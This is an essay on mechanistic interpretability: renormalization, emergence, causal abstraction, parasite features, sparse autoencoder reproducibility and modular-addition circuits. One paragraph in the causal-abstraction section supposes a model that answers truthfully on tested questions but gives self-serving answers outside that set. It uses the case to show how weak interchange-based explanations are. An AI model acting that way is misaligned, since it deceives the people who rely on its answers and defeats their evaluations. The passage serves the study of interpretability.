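Kadanoff could group neighbouring spins because atoms have positions, but hidden neurons have no positions that would make some of them neighbours. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their weights, doesn't change the function the network computes.

In *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to construct the missing distance between neurons. They study grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only later begins to answer new ones correctly. Their networks have 500 hidden neurons and learn to add numbers modulo 97. Two neurons count as strongly coupled if they respond to the same examples and have similar effects on the output. Chen and colleagues place the neurons in a line so that strongly coupled ones sit close together, merge adjacent pairs into 250 blocks and compare the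 couplings before and after. The critical exponents they get this way are within 1 to 10% of those they measure directly from 30 training runs.

This attempt is more concrete than most, but coupling depends only weakly on the distance it constructs. The closest 2.5% of neuron pairs are on average only 2.1 times as strongly coupled as the most distant 2.5%, whereas in the standard Ising model the coupling drops to zero beyond the nearest neighbour. Chen and colleagues show that coupling does not decline with distance under a random ordering, but this is a weak test, because an ordering chosen to put strongly coupled neurons together would produce some decline even if the couplings were random. The agreement between the exponents is better evidence, though it comes from a two-layer network doing one kind of arithmetic.

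There is also no agreed scale. *Renormalization Redux* lists at least three candidates: the network's width, its depth and some scale in the data. Greenspan and colleagues consider several more, including context length and the size of kernel eigenvalues, and suspect that the right scale, if there is one, combines several of these. A poor choice can ruin the result even in physics. If we sum over alternate spins in the two-dimensional Ising model, we get an exact description in which distant spins interact directly. Dropping those long-range couplings makes the description simple again but no longer exact.

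Nobody has identified a fixed point for trained language models, and Greenspan and colleagues see no fundamental reason why the space of networks must contain any. They also expect that a faithful coarse description may need a large number of features, whereas a magnet needs two relevant variables. They don't claim that networks are renormalizable in the strict physical sense. They warn that the guarantees may weaken outside idealised cases and that the tools may need too much compute to run on the largest models. The group plans to start with networks trained on artificial data whose hierarchy is known, and to use the results to build a general tool that could compete with sparse autoencoders.

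A reader of *Renormalization Redux* raised a problem that seems to me deeper than any of these: a trained network may be more like a tiger than a gas. The reader asked whether field theory, given chemical measurements from every point in a tiger's body in scrambled order, could tell its tissues apart or only describe its overall thermodynamics. *Renormalization Redux* responds with an analogy to impurities in a metal, where physicists can model the few nearest impurities individually and treat the distant ones as noise. Similarly, one might describe in detail the few circuits that matter for a given behaviour and renormalize the rest. This approach is sensible, but it requires finding those circuits first, which renormalization doesn't do.

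### Theories of the average case

Simon and colleagues have a different aim for physics-style theory. They expect a "learning mechanics" that would predict aggregate quantities, such as a network's error after a given amount of training. It would relate to mechanistic interpretability roughly as physics relates to biology. They favor accurate predictions of the average case over strict bounds on the worst case, and they accept that the theory will fail for some small or specially constructed networks.

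Howard and colleagues' method already gives one prediction of this type. If the eigenvalues and the target both fall off as k^−(1+α), where k numbers the modes from largest to smallest, the error on noiseless data is proportional to η^−α. With α = 0.2, doubling the data cuts the error by 13%. A law like this can help a developer decide how much data to buy. It covers only the average error, so it can't supply the bound Greenspan and colleagues want.

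Ringel argues that theory can't give us everything, and calls this argument the explainability paradox. If we had easily solved equations for the outputs of a network trained on a particular dataset, we could solve them instead of training the network and get an excellent classifier with almost no computation, which is very unlikely to be possible. His main hope is therefore universality, which would let a simple model capture some aspects of a network without reproducing all of it. The paradox is a weaker objection to descriptions of trained networks, because the training has already been done.

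### When a new ability counts as emergent

AI researchers often call an ability emergent if it appears suddenly as models grow. In an early example, a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of three-digit additions right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, argue that such a jump isn't enough, and that emergence requires a coarse description of the network's internal workings that predicts its behaviour so well that knowing the individual weights and activations wouldn't improve the prediction.

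Part of their case is that jumps in performance can depend on how we score the answers. Suppose the answer to a sum has four digits and a model gets each digit right independently. Accuracies of 32%, 53% and 95% per digit would produce about 1%, 8% and 80% of answers fully correct, so a fairly steady improvement would look like a leap. Even a real leap might not involve any internal reorganisation, since a program can start working once someone adds its last missing line.

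Krakauer and colleagues also explain why physics is an imperfect guide. They use the term "knowledge-out" emergence for cases like a crystal, whose large-scale properties come from many nearly identical atoms following simple rules. A language model is a "knowledge-in" system, because training adjusts every weight individually to fit an enormous body of text. Such systems can still have coarse variables that make the details unnecessary for predicting their behavior, as flocks of birds and economies do, but they don't have to. At the extreme, a model could match the complexity of its data piece by piece, and no shorter description would predict what it does.

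Their standard needs a safeguard against trivial descriptions. Liu and Zhang (2026) point out in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* that merging every state of a system into one gives a coarse description that is perfectly consistent but useless. Woodward's first condition rules this out, because an intervention can't change a variable that has only one value.

The network trained on Othello moves is one of the better candidates that Krakauer and colleagues discuss, since it seems to carry a compressed representation of the board. They are still cautious because another study found that the supposed board model might be a large collection of separate rules of thumb, and because they consider the evidence that the network uses the representation to choose legal moves weak. To settle either point, we would have to change the represented board and check whether the network's moves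 change as the simpler description predicts.

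## Mapping a network to an algorithm, and when the mapping is trivial

Causal abstraction is a formal version of this check. It starts with a network, a simpler algorithm that may describe it, and a map that translates states of the network into states of the algorithm. We can intervene on the network, let it run and translate the result. Or we can translate the intervention, make it on the algorithm and let that run. If both routes always lead to the same result, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. Geiger and colleagues express this as an equation, which in slightly simplified notation is

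τ(Run(L, i)) = Run(H, ω(i))

where L is the network, H the algorithm, i an intervention on the network and ω(i) the matching intervention on the algorithm. The map τ translates the states.

Two programs can give the same outputs by different steps, and we can tell them apart by intervening on the steps. *Causal Abstraction* therefore recommends the condition as a safeguard against "just-so" stories unrelated to a model's internal workings. But *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that the equation alone doesn't specify where in the network each step takes place. A stricter version, constructive abstraction, specifies this by sorting the network's neurons into separate groups, one for each variable of the algorithm, and leaving any other neurons out of the description.

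### A network small enough to check

The thirteen-variable network of Geiger and colleagues takes two pairs of inputs. The proposed algorithm checks whether the first pair matches, whether the second pair matches, and whether the two answers agree. Psychologists use the same task, with shapes in place of numbers, to test for abstract thought. Humans and chimpanzees can do it, but pigeons have not shown that they can.

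Let a be the size of the difference within the first pair and b the size of the difference within the second. In the first hidden layer, the activations of units 1 and 2 add up to a, and those of units 3 and 4 add up to b. The next layer computes a − b and b − a, with negative results set to zero, and also a and b themselves. The output unit adds the first two of these numbers, which gives |a − b|, and subtracts 0.99 times each of the others:

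y = ReLU(|a − b| − 0.99(a + b))

ReLU is the function that turns negative numbers into zero. An output of zero means that the two answers agree. Geiger and colleagues print the two weights of 0.99 as positive, but the example works only if they are negative, as we can see by trying every case with inputs of 0 and 1:

| a | b | Answer from the algorithm | y with −0.99 | y with +0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
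| 0 | 0 | agree | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | disagree | 0.01 | 1.99 |
| 0 | 1 | disagree | 0.01 | 1.99 |
| 1 | 1 | agree | 0 | 1.98 |

Researchers test the intermediate steps with interchange interventions. They run the network on one input, the base, but overwrite some of its activations with the values they take on another input, the source. Suppose the base is (1, 0, 1, 1), where only the second pair matches, so y = 0.01. In the source, (0, 0, 1, 0), the first pair matches, and units 1 and 2 are both zero. If we copy those two activations into the base run, a becomes 0 and y becomes 0, which means "agree". Changing the algorithm's first answer from "different" to "same" also changes its output to "agree".

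The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. This network has 16 possible inputs, so there are 256 combinations of base and source, and 512 swaps if we test both intermediate steps. The network and the algorithm agree on all 512, so the accuracy is 100%. With the weights as printed, the accuracy would be 75%, because the network would give the wrong answer whenever both pairs differ.

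Interchange interventions use only activations that some input produces, and this restriction matters even in this example. Under Geiger and colleagues' map, a pair matches if its two hidden units have equal activations, which on real inputs happens only when both are zero. If we forced both units to 5, the map would still give "same", but the later layers would respond as they do to a difference of 10.

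### Where a description holds

The algorithm matches the network perfectly when the inputs are 0 or 1, but not always when they can be any real number. For example, if a = 1 and b = 0.004, both pairs differ, so the algorithm's answer is "agree". But y = 0.996 − 0.99 × 1.004, which is about 0.002, so the network's answer is "disagree". When a is the larger difference, y is positive exactly when 0.01a > 1.99b, or a > 199b. If we draw all four inputs at random between 0 and 1, this error occurs in about one in 150 sets of inputs. A test on 100 random sets would miss it about half the time.

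A different description works for all real inputs: the network answers "disagree" exactly when one difference is more than 199 times the other. For inputs of 0 and 1, this is equivalent to the original algorithm. The original is therefore correct within a limited domain, and the broader description shows where that domain ends.

We can't determine a description's domain from its accuracy score alone. A description that scores 78% could be slightly wrong everywhere, or exactly right for some inputs and useless for others. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) present a method for distinguishing these cases in *Bucketing the Good Apples*. They trained GPT-2-small on a task whose answer is "(p and q) or r", where p, q and r are simple comparisons that are each true half the time. One location in the model's seventh layer seemed to hold the final answer, with an accuracy of about 78%. They then sorted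 the inputs into two groups within which swaps nearly always worked. "p and q" was always false in one group and always true in the other.

We would expect this if the location held only r. Swaps within a group would always work, and swaps between the groups would fail half the time, which gives an overall accuracy of 81%. The failures also pointed to a missing step, "p and q", which Li and colleagues later found elsewhere in the model.

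Almost any description will look good if we can choose the inputs after seeing where it works. Li and colleagues guard against this by training a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to. In this example, the classifier could predict the group from p, q and r alone.

### Learning the map

Few trained networks are as tidy as the thirteen-variable one. When Geiger and other colleagues trained a network on the same task, they could not match the algorithm's steps to separate groups of neurons. They succeeded after rotating a layer's activations, which means describing the same points using different axes.

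In the earlier three-neuron layer, for example, we can choose axes so that one is the French direction. Suppose the base has activations (2, 1, 3), with a French strength of 2, and the source has (4, −3, 5), with a strength of 0. Copying only the French strength from source to base gives (0.8, −0.6, 3), which changes two neurons but leaves the base's values along the other axes unchanged.

Distributed alignment search finds such axes automatically:

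1. Choose a step of the algorithm, a layer of the network and a number of dimensions.
2. Pick a base and a source, and work out the algorithm's answer after the swap.
3. Rotate both sets of activations, copy the chosen dimensions from source to base, rotate back and run the remaining layers.
4. Adjust the rotation so that the network's answer moves closer to the algorithm's, and repeat with other inputs.

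Training adjusts only the rotation and leaves the network's weights fixed. The rotation is one kind of alignment map. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be a rotation, or even linear, and a more flexible map will usually score higher. But a flexible enough map can perform the algorithm's computation itself.

### Any algorithm for any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with unlimited flexibility the test always succeeds. If the alignment map can be any one-to-one function, then every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that meets five assumptions:

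1. The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
3. Every layer has some possible activations that lead to each output.
4. The network is deep and wide enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

Most of these conditions are fairly mild for a language model. Sutter and colleagues prove that, if we ignore rounding, a transformer (the usual design for language models) with random weights satisfies the second with probability 1.

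The proof constructs the map explicitly. For two inputs P and Q, the map turns the activations for P into a list of new numbers, say (p₁, p₂), and those for Q into (q₁, q₂), so that each number on its own identifies the input it came from. An interchange intervention then produces a mixture such as (q₁, p₂). No input produces this mixture, so the map can translate it back into any activations not already in use. The proof picks activations that lead to the answer the algorithm would give, which makes the map in effect a lookup table with the right answer for every possible swap. Enough such activations always exist because a small enough change in the activations leaves the network's answer the same, so each answer has a region of activations that produce it.

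In practice, researchers have to learn a map from examples, so Sutter and colleagues tested how well learned maps work. They used reversible neural networks as flexible alignment maps and compared them with linear ones. The first task was again to compare two pairs, but each item was now a list of four numbers, and the network had three layers of 16 neurons. Accuracy dropped substantially in the third layer with linear maps but was close to perfect in all three layers with the flexible ones. Even on an untrained network with random weights, the most complex map scored above 80%, where chance is 50%.

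The results for language models were more extreme. Each test sentence names two people, one of whom then gives something to the other. If the two are Kristi and Juana and Kristi is the giver, the model should complete the sentence with Juana. The algorithm has a single intermediate variable, which records whether the giver was the first or second person named. Sutter and colleagues tried to match the algorithm to Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With a flexible map, they got a perfect score for untrained models of every size, although an untrained model can't complete any sentence sensibly.

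A perfect score for a trained model, using the same kind of map, is therefore no evidence that the model uses the algorithm. With linear maps, by contrast, the 410-million-parameter model's score rose during training roughly in step with the model's own performance and came close to perfect only at the end. A high linear score is therefore more informative, because a model that had learned nothing would not have produced it. But the linear score was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a linear map may supply some of the solution.

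### How many explanations fit

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ask how many explanations of a single small network pass the usual tests. Their first example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One algorithm for XOR checks that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another checks whether the first is true without the second, or the second without the first.

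They tried only two candidate algorithms and found that both could be matched to the network with perfect interchange accuracy, in 159 ways altogether. They also searched for circuits, parts of the network that give the right answers by themselves. They found 85, and the neurons in each could be consistently interpreted as logic gates in about 536 ways on average, which gives more than 45,000 explanations of a network with six hidden neurons.

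As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700. None of the networks had exactly one circuit interpretation. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

Forbidding complicated alignment maps wouldn't help here, because these explanations already use simple ones, which label the activations of a neuron or group of neurons as 0 or 1. However, the totals overstate the disagreement, because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two different sets of neurons as two incompatible explanations. XOR also has only four possible inputs, so there is little evidence to rule explanations out. When they trained networks to compute several logic gates at once,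 the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. A language model has far more to compute, which may reduce the number of explanations, but it is also far wider, which may increase it. We can't tell which effect is larger, because nobody can enumerate a language model's circuits.

An instrumentalist can accept several explanations if they all predict well. Physicists similarly accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. A realist has more trouble accepting both "at least one, but not both" and its rival, because they describe different intermediate steps and the same tests support each.

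### Rocks and automata

Philosophers ran into this problem long before interpretability research began. In 1988 Putnam claimed that every ordinary open physical system implements every finite automaton, an abstract machine that moves between a fixed set of states. Suppose an automaton goes through states A, B and A, while a rock goes through three physical states as it warms in the sun. If we call the rock's first and third states "A" and its second "B", the rock has run the automaton. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the trick is to relabel the physical states after the fact.

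In 1992 John Searle argued that syntax is not intrinsic to physics and that an observer assigns the symbols and rules. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) accepts this about symbols assigned from outside, but denies that computation consists only of such symbols. The dispute matters to a realist about networks because, if the observer alone decides which algorithm a system runs, there is no fact for a description to get right.

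The usual reply to Putnam is that a mapping must fit both what the system did in one run and what it would have done from a different state, which the rock's labels don't cover. David Chalmers added that an automaton's state should have several parts, each corresponding to a separate part of the physical system. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) reports a further argument from Putnam that a mapping can cover even all these hypothetical cases if we may define physical states however we like, including by long lists joined by "or". *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) replies that, with states defined this way, nothing in the system corresponds to an intervention on the automaton unless the system is physically organised to update the relevant variables.

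This reply works well for rocks but less well for networks. Geiger and colleagues point out that Sutter and colleagues' theorem is essentially a stronger triviality argument, because it applies even when the mapping must hold under interventions. For every swap in the algorithm, the map gives activations to put into the network, and the network's own later layers then produce the right answer. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* dismisses Putnam's argument because a wall doesn't give independent outputs in response to different inputs. A network does, so this reply is also less effective for networks.

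### Restricting the map

The obvious response is to allow only linear maps, which have far less room for a lookup table. The next layer also begins by taking weighted sums of activations, so it can easily use information in linear form. Geiger and colleagues say that nobody has yet found a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly.

Some smaller networks represent information nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues cite recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, in which a vector's direction encodes the symbol and its length encodes the symbol's position. Researchers would miss such a representation if they allowed only linear maps. If they allow more complex maps, they must decide how complex is too complex, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to do that. Researchers had already had much the same argument about probes and never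 settled it.

Linear maps can also find things that aren't there. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with an extra neuron that registers whether the subject of a sentence is masculine or feminine, but connects to nothing later in the model. To put numbers on their example, let the extra neuron be −1 for "the man" and 1 for "the woman". A second neuron makes the verb plural if its value is above zero and singular if its value is below. Both subjects are singular, so let this second neuron be −0.5 for each. The activations are then (−1, −0.5) for "the man" and (1, −0.5) for "the woman".

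We can also treat the diagonal direction, which weights both neurons equally, as a feature. Copying its value from "the woman" to "the man" changes the activations to (0, 0.5), and the verb becomes plural. Copying its value from "the man" to "the woman" gives (0, −1.5), and the verb stays singular. These results match an algorithm in which feminine subjects take plural verbs, even though the gender neuron has no effect on the verb. Sutter and colleagues call the diagonal direction a parasite feature because it combines a direction that distinguishes the inputs with an unrelated direction that controls the output.

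This particular algorithm is easy to reject, because "the woman" takes a singular verb when nothing is swapped. A wrong algorithm is more likely to be believed when it gives the right answers on ordinary inputs. Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy, and it might do so by carrying a one, as children learn to. If the model has a variable for the carry, copying its value from 18 + 11 = 29, which has no carry, into 27 + 64 = 91, which has one, should change the answer from 91 to 81. No such variable was found using rotations alone, but one was found using a slightly more flexible map that also applies a linear transformation to two of the rotated dimensions.

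Several findings suggest that this variable is a parasite. When Sutter and colleagues removed the two dimensions from the model, it still got 98.8% of the sums right, compared with about 99.1% when they removed two random dimensions. This isn't conclusive, because models sometimes compensate for a missing part. But the researchers could also use the direction that registers a carry to shift the answer by amounts other than ten, which carrying a one would never do.

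They then looked at where ordinary inputs lay along the two dimensions. They consider the number of a sentence's subject a genuine feature. Singular sentences already lay in the region that leads to singular verbs, and plural sentences in the region that leads to plural verbs, so a swap moved a sentence to where sentences of the other kind normally are. For the carry variable, sums with and without a carry were easy to tell apart, but both lay in a region where the answer stays the same, and the swap had to push them out of it.

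Parasite features extend an older dispute about the dormant pathways that Makelov and colleagues reported. In these "interpretability illusions", a swap combines a direction that has no effect on the output with one that affects the output but is inactive on ordinary inputs. Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine feature can also overlap with directions that later layers don't use. French text might raise the activations of two neurons when later layers use only one of them, and copying both would then be harmless. Wu and colleagues are right about such cases, so we can't reject a feature just because part of it has no effect. But the two neurons in the French case rise together on ordinary text, whereas in the gender example the neuron that controls the verb has the same value for "the man" and "the woman" and changes only because of the swap.

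### Testing on new inputs

Another response to the theorem is to require that a map work on inputs it wasn't trained on. This exposes lookup tables to some extent. When Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, its accuracy was low. The near-perfect scores came from new sentences that used familiar names. The result therefore depends on how much the new inputs differ from the training inputs.

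Parasite features are harder to expose with held-out data. The maps that Sutter and colleagues found in 2026 did well on sentences and sums held back from training. If a model has one direction that registers a carry and another that raises the answer by ten, a map that joins them should work on new sums too. To catch a parasite feature, we have to test whether the model uses the variable when nobody intervenes, for example by removing the variable or checking where ordinary inputs lie.

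A map that passes both kinds of test is much better evidence than a high score alone. Passing both still wouldn't guarantee that there is only one explanation, since Méloux and colleagues' simple labels could pass them too.

### Cheap implementation, demanding explanation

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and are willing to say that a network implements every algorithm that some map can match to it. They instead restrict what counts as an explanation. Their example is a circuit for the two-pairs task. It first works out whether the first pair matches (D₁), then works out the final answer from all four inputs in a single step (D₂). It never checks the second pair separately.

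We can nevertheless recover the missing step. The second pair matches exactly when D₁ and D₂ have the same value, so a one-to-one map turns this circuit into the original three-step algorithm. But to set the answer for the second pair to "different", we have to make D₂ the opposite of whatever D₁ is, so the intervention itself includes some of the calculation.

Many people would deny that the odd circuit runs the three-step algorithm. Geiger and colleagues think this intuition is really about explanation. They argue that if we cared only about one fixed set of inputs and one finished system, it would be hard to ask for more than the map, because we could use it to control the system and to answer correctly every what-if question posed in the algorithm's terms. But we almost always care about more. We see only a small sample of a model's behaviour and want to know what it will do elsewhere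 and how further training will change it. The task itself is also usually vague, so no list of inputs covers it.

A child who compares pairs of shapes by the three-step algorithm should also be able to compare a pair of shapes with a pair of arrows, once she can tell up from down. To predict that a network can do this too, we need to know that arrows will affect its variable for "same" in the way that shapes do. We have reason to expect this if the map picks out a variable the network itself uses, but not if the map works by looking up known inputs. Geiger and colleagues expect, however, that the right restrictions on maps will depend on the kind of system and task.

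It may seem odd to say that a network implements an algorithm when the map does most of the computation, and a realist may prefer to reserve the word for stricter cases. The choice of word matters less than recognizing how weak the claim is. Suppose a model answers truthfully on every question in some large set. Its answers fit the algorithm "give the true answer", but they also fit "give the true answer if the question is in this set, and otherwise give whichever answer benefits the model". Both algorithms give the same answers throughout the set, so if the theorem's assumptions hold, an unrestricted map can match the model perfectly to either. They differ only on questions outside the set, which are the questions we wanted the explanation to cover.

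## Whether the same features and algorithms recur across networks

When several explanations fit one network equally well, we can check which of them also fit other networks. An explanation that came from an accident of one training run shouldn't recur in the next. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues proposed the universality hypothesis, which holds that different networks trained on similar data learn similar features and connect them in similar ways. Their evidence, which they called anecdotal, was that several image models had neurons that detect edges or curves.

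Researchers now use the word "universality" for three claims:

- different networks learn similar features
- different networks learn the same algorithm
- networks behave alike because, for a known reason, most of their details don't matter

Physicists mean only the last of these, as when xenon and a uniaxial magnet share a critical exponent. If every network contained the same features, networks would be more like samples of a single fluid, and their similar behaviour wouldn't be very puzzling.

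Finding the same feature in two networks suggests that it isn't an accident of either, but doesn't show that either network uses it. If two networks share an algorithm, we can study one and predict how the other will respond to an intervention. In both cases, we can't infer that a third network will be similar unless we know why the first two are. Guggenheim had the same problem when he found that eight fluids behaved alike but had no theory to explain why. A failure to recur is also weaker evidence against a description than it seems because, as Woodward argued about brains, a description can be stable in one kind of system even if it fits no other kind.

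### Two dictionaries for one network

Before comparing networks, we should check that sparse autoencoders trained on the same network learn the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two sparse autoencoders on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. Each had 32,768 features, and both were trained on the same text in the same order. They differed only in the random seed, which sets their initial weights.

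Paulo and Belrose paired the features of the two dictionaries to make the pairs as similar as possible overall. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if the directions are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. An autoencoder uses one direction to detect a feature and another to rebuild the activations from it. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner for both directions, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time. Although this allows angles of up to 46 degrees, it is a strict standard, because two random directions in this model's 768-dimensional space nearly always have a cosine within 0.1 of zero.

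Only 42% of the features met this standard. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, 30% did. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these features had clear meanings. One was for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its label predicted its activity well, but the feature matched to it in the other dictionary was almost unrelated. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations rather than a full list of the features the model uses.

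This counts every feature equally, however little it matters to the model. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and compared what stable and unstable features contribute. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. The unstable features were active less often, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four of them for every stable one. Removing the stable features still damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more. The unstable ones mostly responded to details of spelling and punctuation.

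When the experiment was repeated on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing, stable features nearly disappeared, but automatic labels could still score well. Checking whether features recur therefore exposes a failure that plausible labels can hide, and the trained model's stable features probably reflect something it learned.

Recurrence also depends on the autoencoder's design. An older design, which penalises the total strength of the features, produced almost no unstable features in the same GPT-2 layer. But it captured 83% of the variation in the activations, compared with 89% for the main design, which keeps exactly 64 features active. A tool with a strong enough bias would find the same features every time whether or not the model used them, so we can't choose a design by repeatability alone.

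Some unstable features may be different coordinates for the same region of activation space. Suppose one autoencoder learns the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another learns (⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔) and (⅔, −⅓, ⅔). The directions in each set are perpendicular to one another, and either set can rebuild any point in the space exactly. But no direction in one set has a cosine above 0.67 with any direction in the other, so by the 0.7 standard the two autoencoders have no features in common.

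Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. The unstable features from different runs had different directions but occupied much the same region. They then built artificial data from 80 independent features and 20 that all lay in one plane. The 80 recurred in almost every run, while the 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time. Unstable features in real models may not all arise this way. Where they do, a realist can defend the region as part of the model's structure, but not any one way of dividing it into features.

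Two dictionaries can also perform alike without sharing many features. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B on 5 million to 50 million samples of activations and compared them with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million. Even with 5 million samples, the dictionaries reconstructed activations nearly as well as the reference. Yet for one common design, only 2% of features strictly matched the reference at 5 million samples, and 29% at 50 million. In another design, a feature from a smaller-data dictionary responded to medical words, while the moderately similar feature it was paired with in the reference responded to mathematical expressions and code. The reference is a single training run, so these percentages measure agreement with that run, not with the model's true features. They do show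 that we can't tell from a good reconstruction score which features a model has.

### Features that keep splitting

The features also depend on the chosen dictionary size. When Bricken and colleagues enlarged their dictionary, a feature for base64, which represents data as plain characters, split into three. One responded to letters, one to digits and one to encoded text. If this splitting eventually stopped, the last features might be basic units that every good description must include.

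In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) looked for canonical units in GPT-2 using eight dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features. They added features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. If adding a feature improved the reconstruction, it carried information that the smaller dictionary had missed, and if the reconstruction got worse, the smaller dictionary already had that information. Small dictionaries are incomplete, since 657 of the 1,536 features in one dictionary, including a feature for the phrase "make sure", had no close counterpart in the dictionary half its size.

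Large dictionaries have a different problem. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can use six features, one for each colour and shape, so a blue square activates two. A large one can use nine, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. Training favours the larger dictionary because it rewards having fewer active features, even though the nine features contain no new information.

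Leask and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice by training another autoencoder on the 49,152 directions in one of their dictionaries. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into features for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with E. Given the labels of a feature's parts, a language model could pick the original feature out of five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

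On average, though, the parts accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions, leaving much of what distinguishes one feature from another unexplained. Having parts doesn't make a feature unreal. Water consists of hydrogen and oxygen, but we still need water to explain why a river floods. There would be reason to include the Einstein feature in an explanation if later layers responded to it differently than to its separate parts, which we can test by intervening. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. An instrumentalist can easily accept this, and a realist can too, but only by giving up the idea that one dictionary contains the model's features and the others are wrong.

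### One algorithm, then two, then one

Modular addition divides a sum by a fixed number and keeps only the remainder. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, because 13 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 12. Small networks can learn this task perfectly, and researchers have studied their solutions in unusual detail.

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a small transformer places each of two numbers on a circle, like the hours on a clock, and adds their angles. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls this the Clock algorithm. The algorithm needs multiplication, since cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. The transformer can multiply using attention, which lets one input affect how much weight another gets.

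Zhong and colleagues then trained similar networks to add modulo 59, but held the attention constant. These networks seemed to use another method, the Pizza algorithm, which averages the two points on the circle. On a 12-hour clock with 30 degrees per hour, the average of 10 and 3 lies at 15 degrees, and the average of 6 and 7 lies at 195 degrees. These averages are on the same line through the centre, and that line gives the sum, which is 1 for both pairs. The method fails for numbers directly opposite each other. The averages of 1 and 7 and of 2 and 8 both lie at the centre, although the sums are 8 and 10.

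The two algorithms give each candidate answer c a different score:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Here w sets how far apart neighbouring numbers are on the circle. The extra factor in the Pizza score is small when a and b are nearly opposite. In a network with constant attention, the Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the scores from each main circle, and the Clock formula for 75%. As Zhong and colleagues gradually restored ordinary attention, networks switched from Pizza to Clock. Many other networks fitted neither algorithm, and only about a third of their one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles. Networks trained to perfect accuracy on the same task seemed to use different algorithms.

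McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clock and Pizza are two versions of one procedure. This procedure resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, although several numbers fit each remainder alone.

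A network can similarly narrow down the answer by using several circles with different spacings. With one circle and a modulus of 59, the Clock formula gives the right answer a score of 1 and the closest wrong answer 0.994, so a little noise could make the wrong answer score higher. The network that Zhong and colleagues analysed had three main circles, on which neighbouring numbers are 17, 3 and 44 steps apart. Adding the Clock scores for these spacings gives the right answer 3 and the best wrong answer only 1.94.

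McCracken and colleagues prove that, if neurons respond to their inputs in simple waves, the number of wave spacings needed for a good margin grows only as the logarithm of the modulus. Trained networks of several designs followed this pattern. In many of them, replacing the neurons with fitted waves left the accuracy at 100%. The abstract procedure is therefore specific enough that a network could fail to fit it.

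In a second study by the same group, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute that the two kinds of network differ as Zhong and colleagues thought. They analysed groups of neurons with the same spacing in hundreds of networks. In both the supposed Clock and Pizza networks, the inputs to these neurons formed a flat disc, as expected from averaging. This was true even of a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In a design that keeps the two numbers separate at first, instead of adding them, the inputs formed the surface of a doughnut in four dimensions. The disc is a flattened projection of that surface.

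The shared geometry is good evidence against the networks using two unrelated algorithms, but Zhong and colleagues also measured differences in the outputs. The score for the right answer depended strongly on a − b in their Pizza example and much less in their Clock example. Two networks can therefore have the same algorithm at one level of description and differ at a more detailed one, just as two programs can sort a list by the same method but store the list differently.

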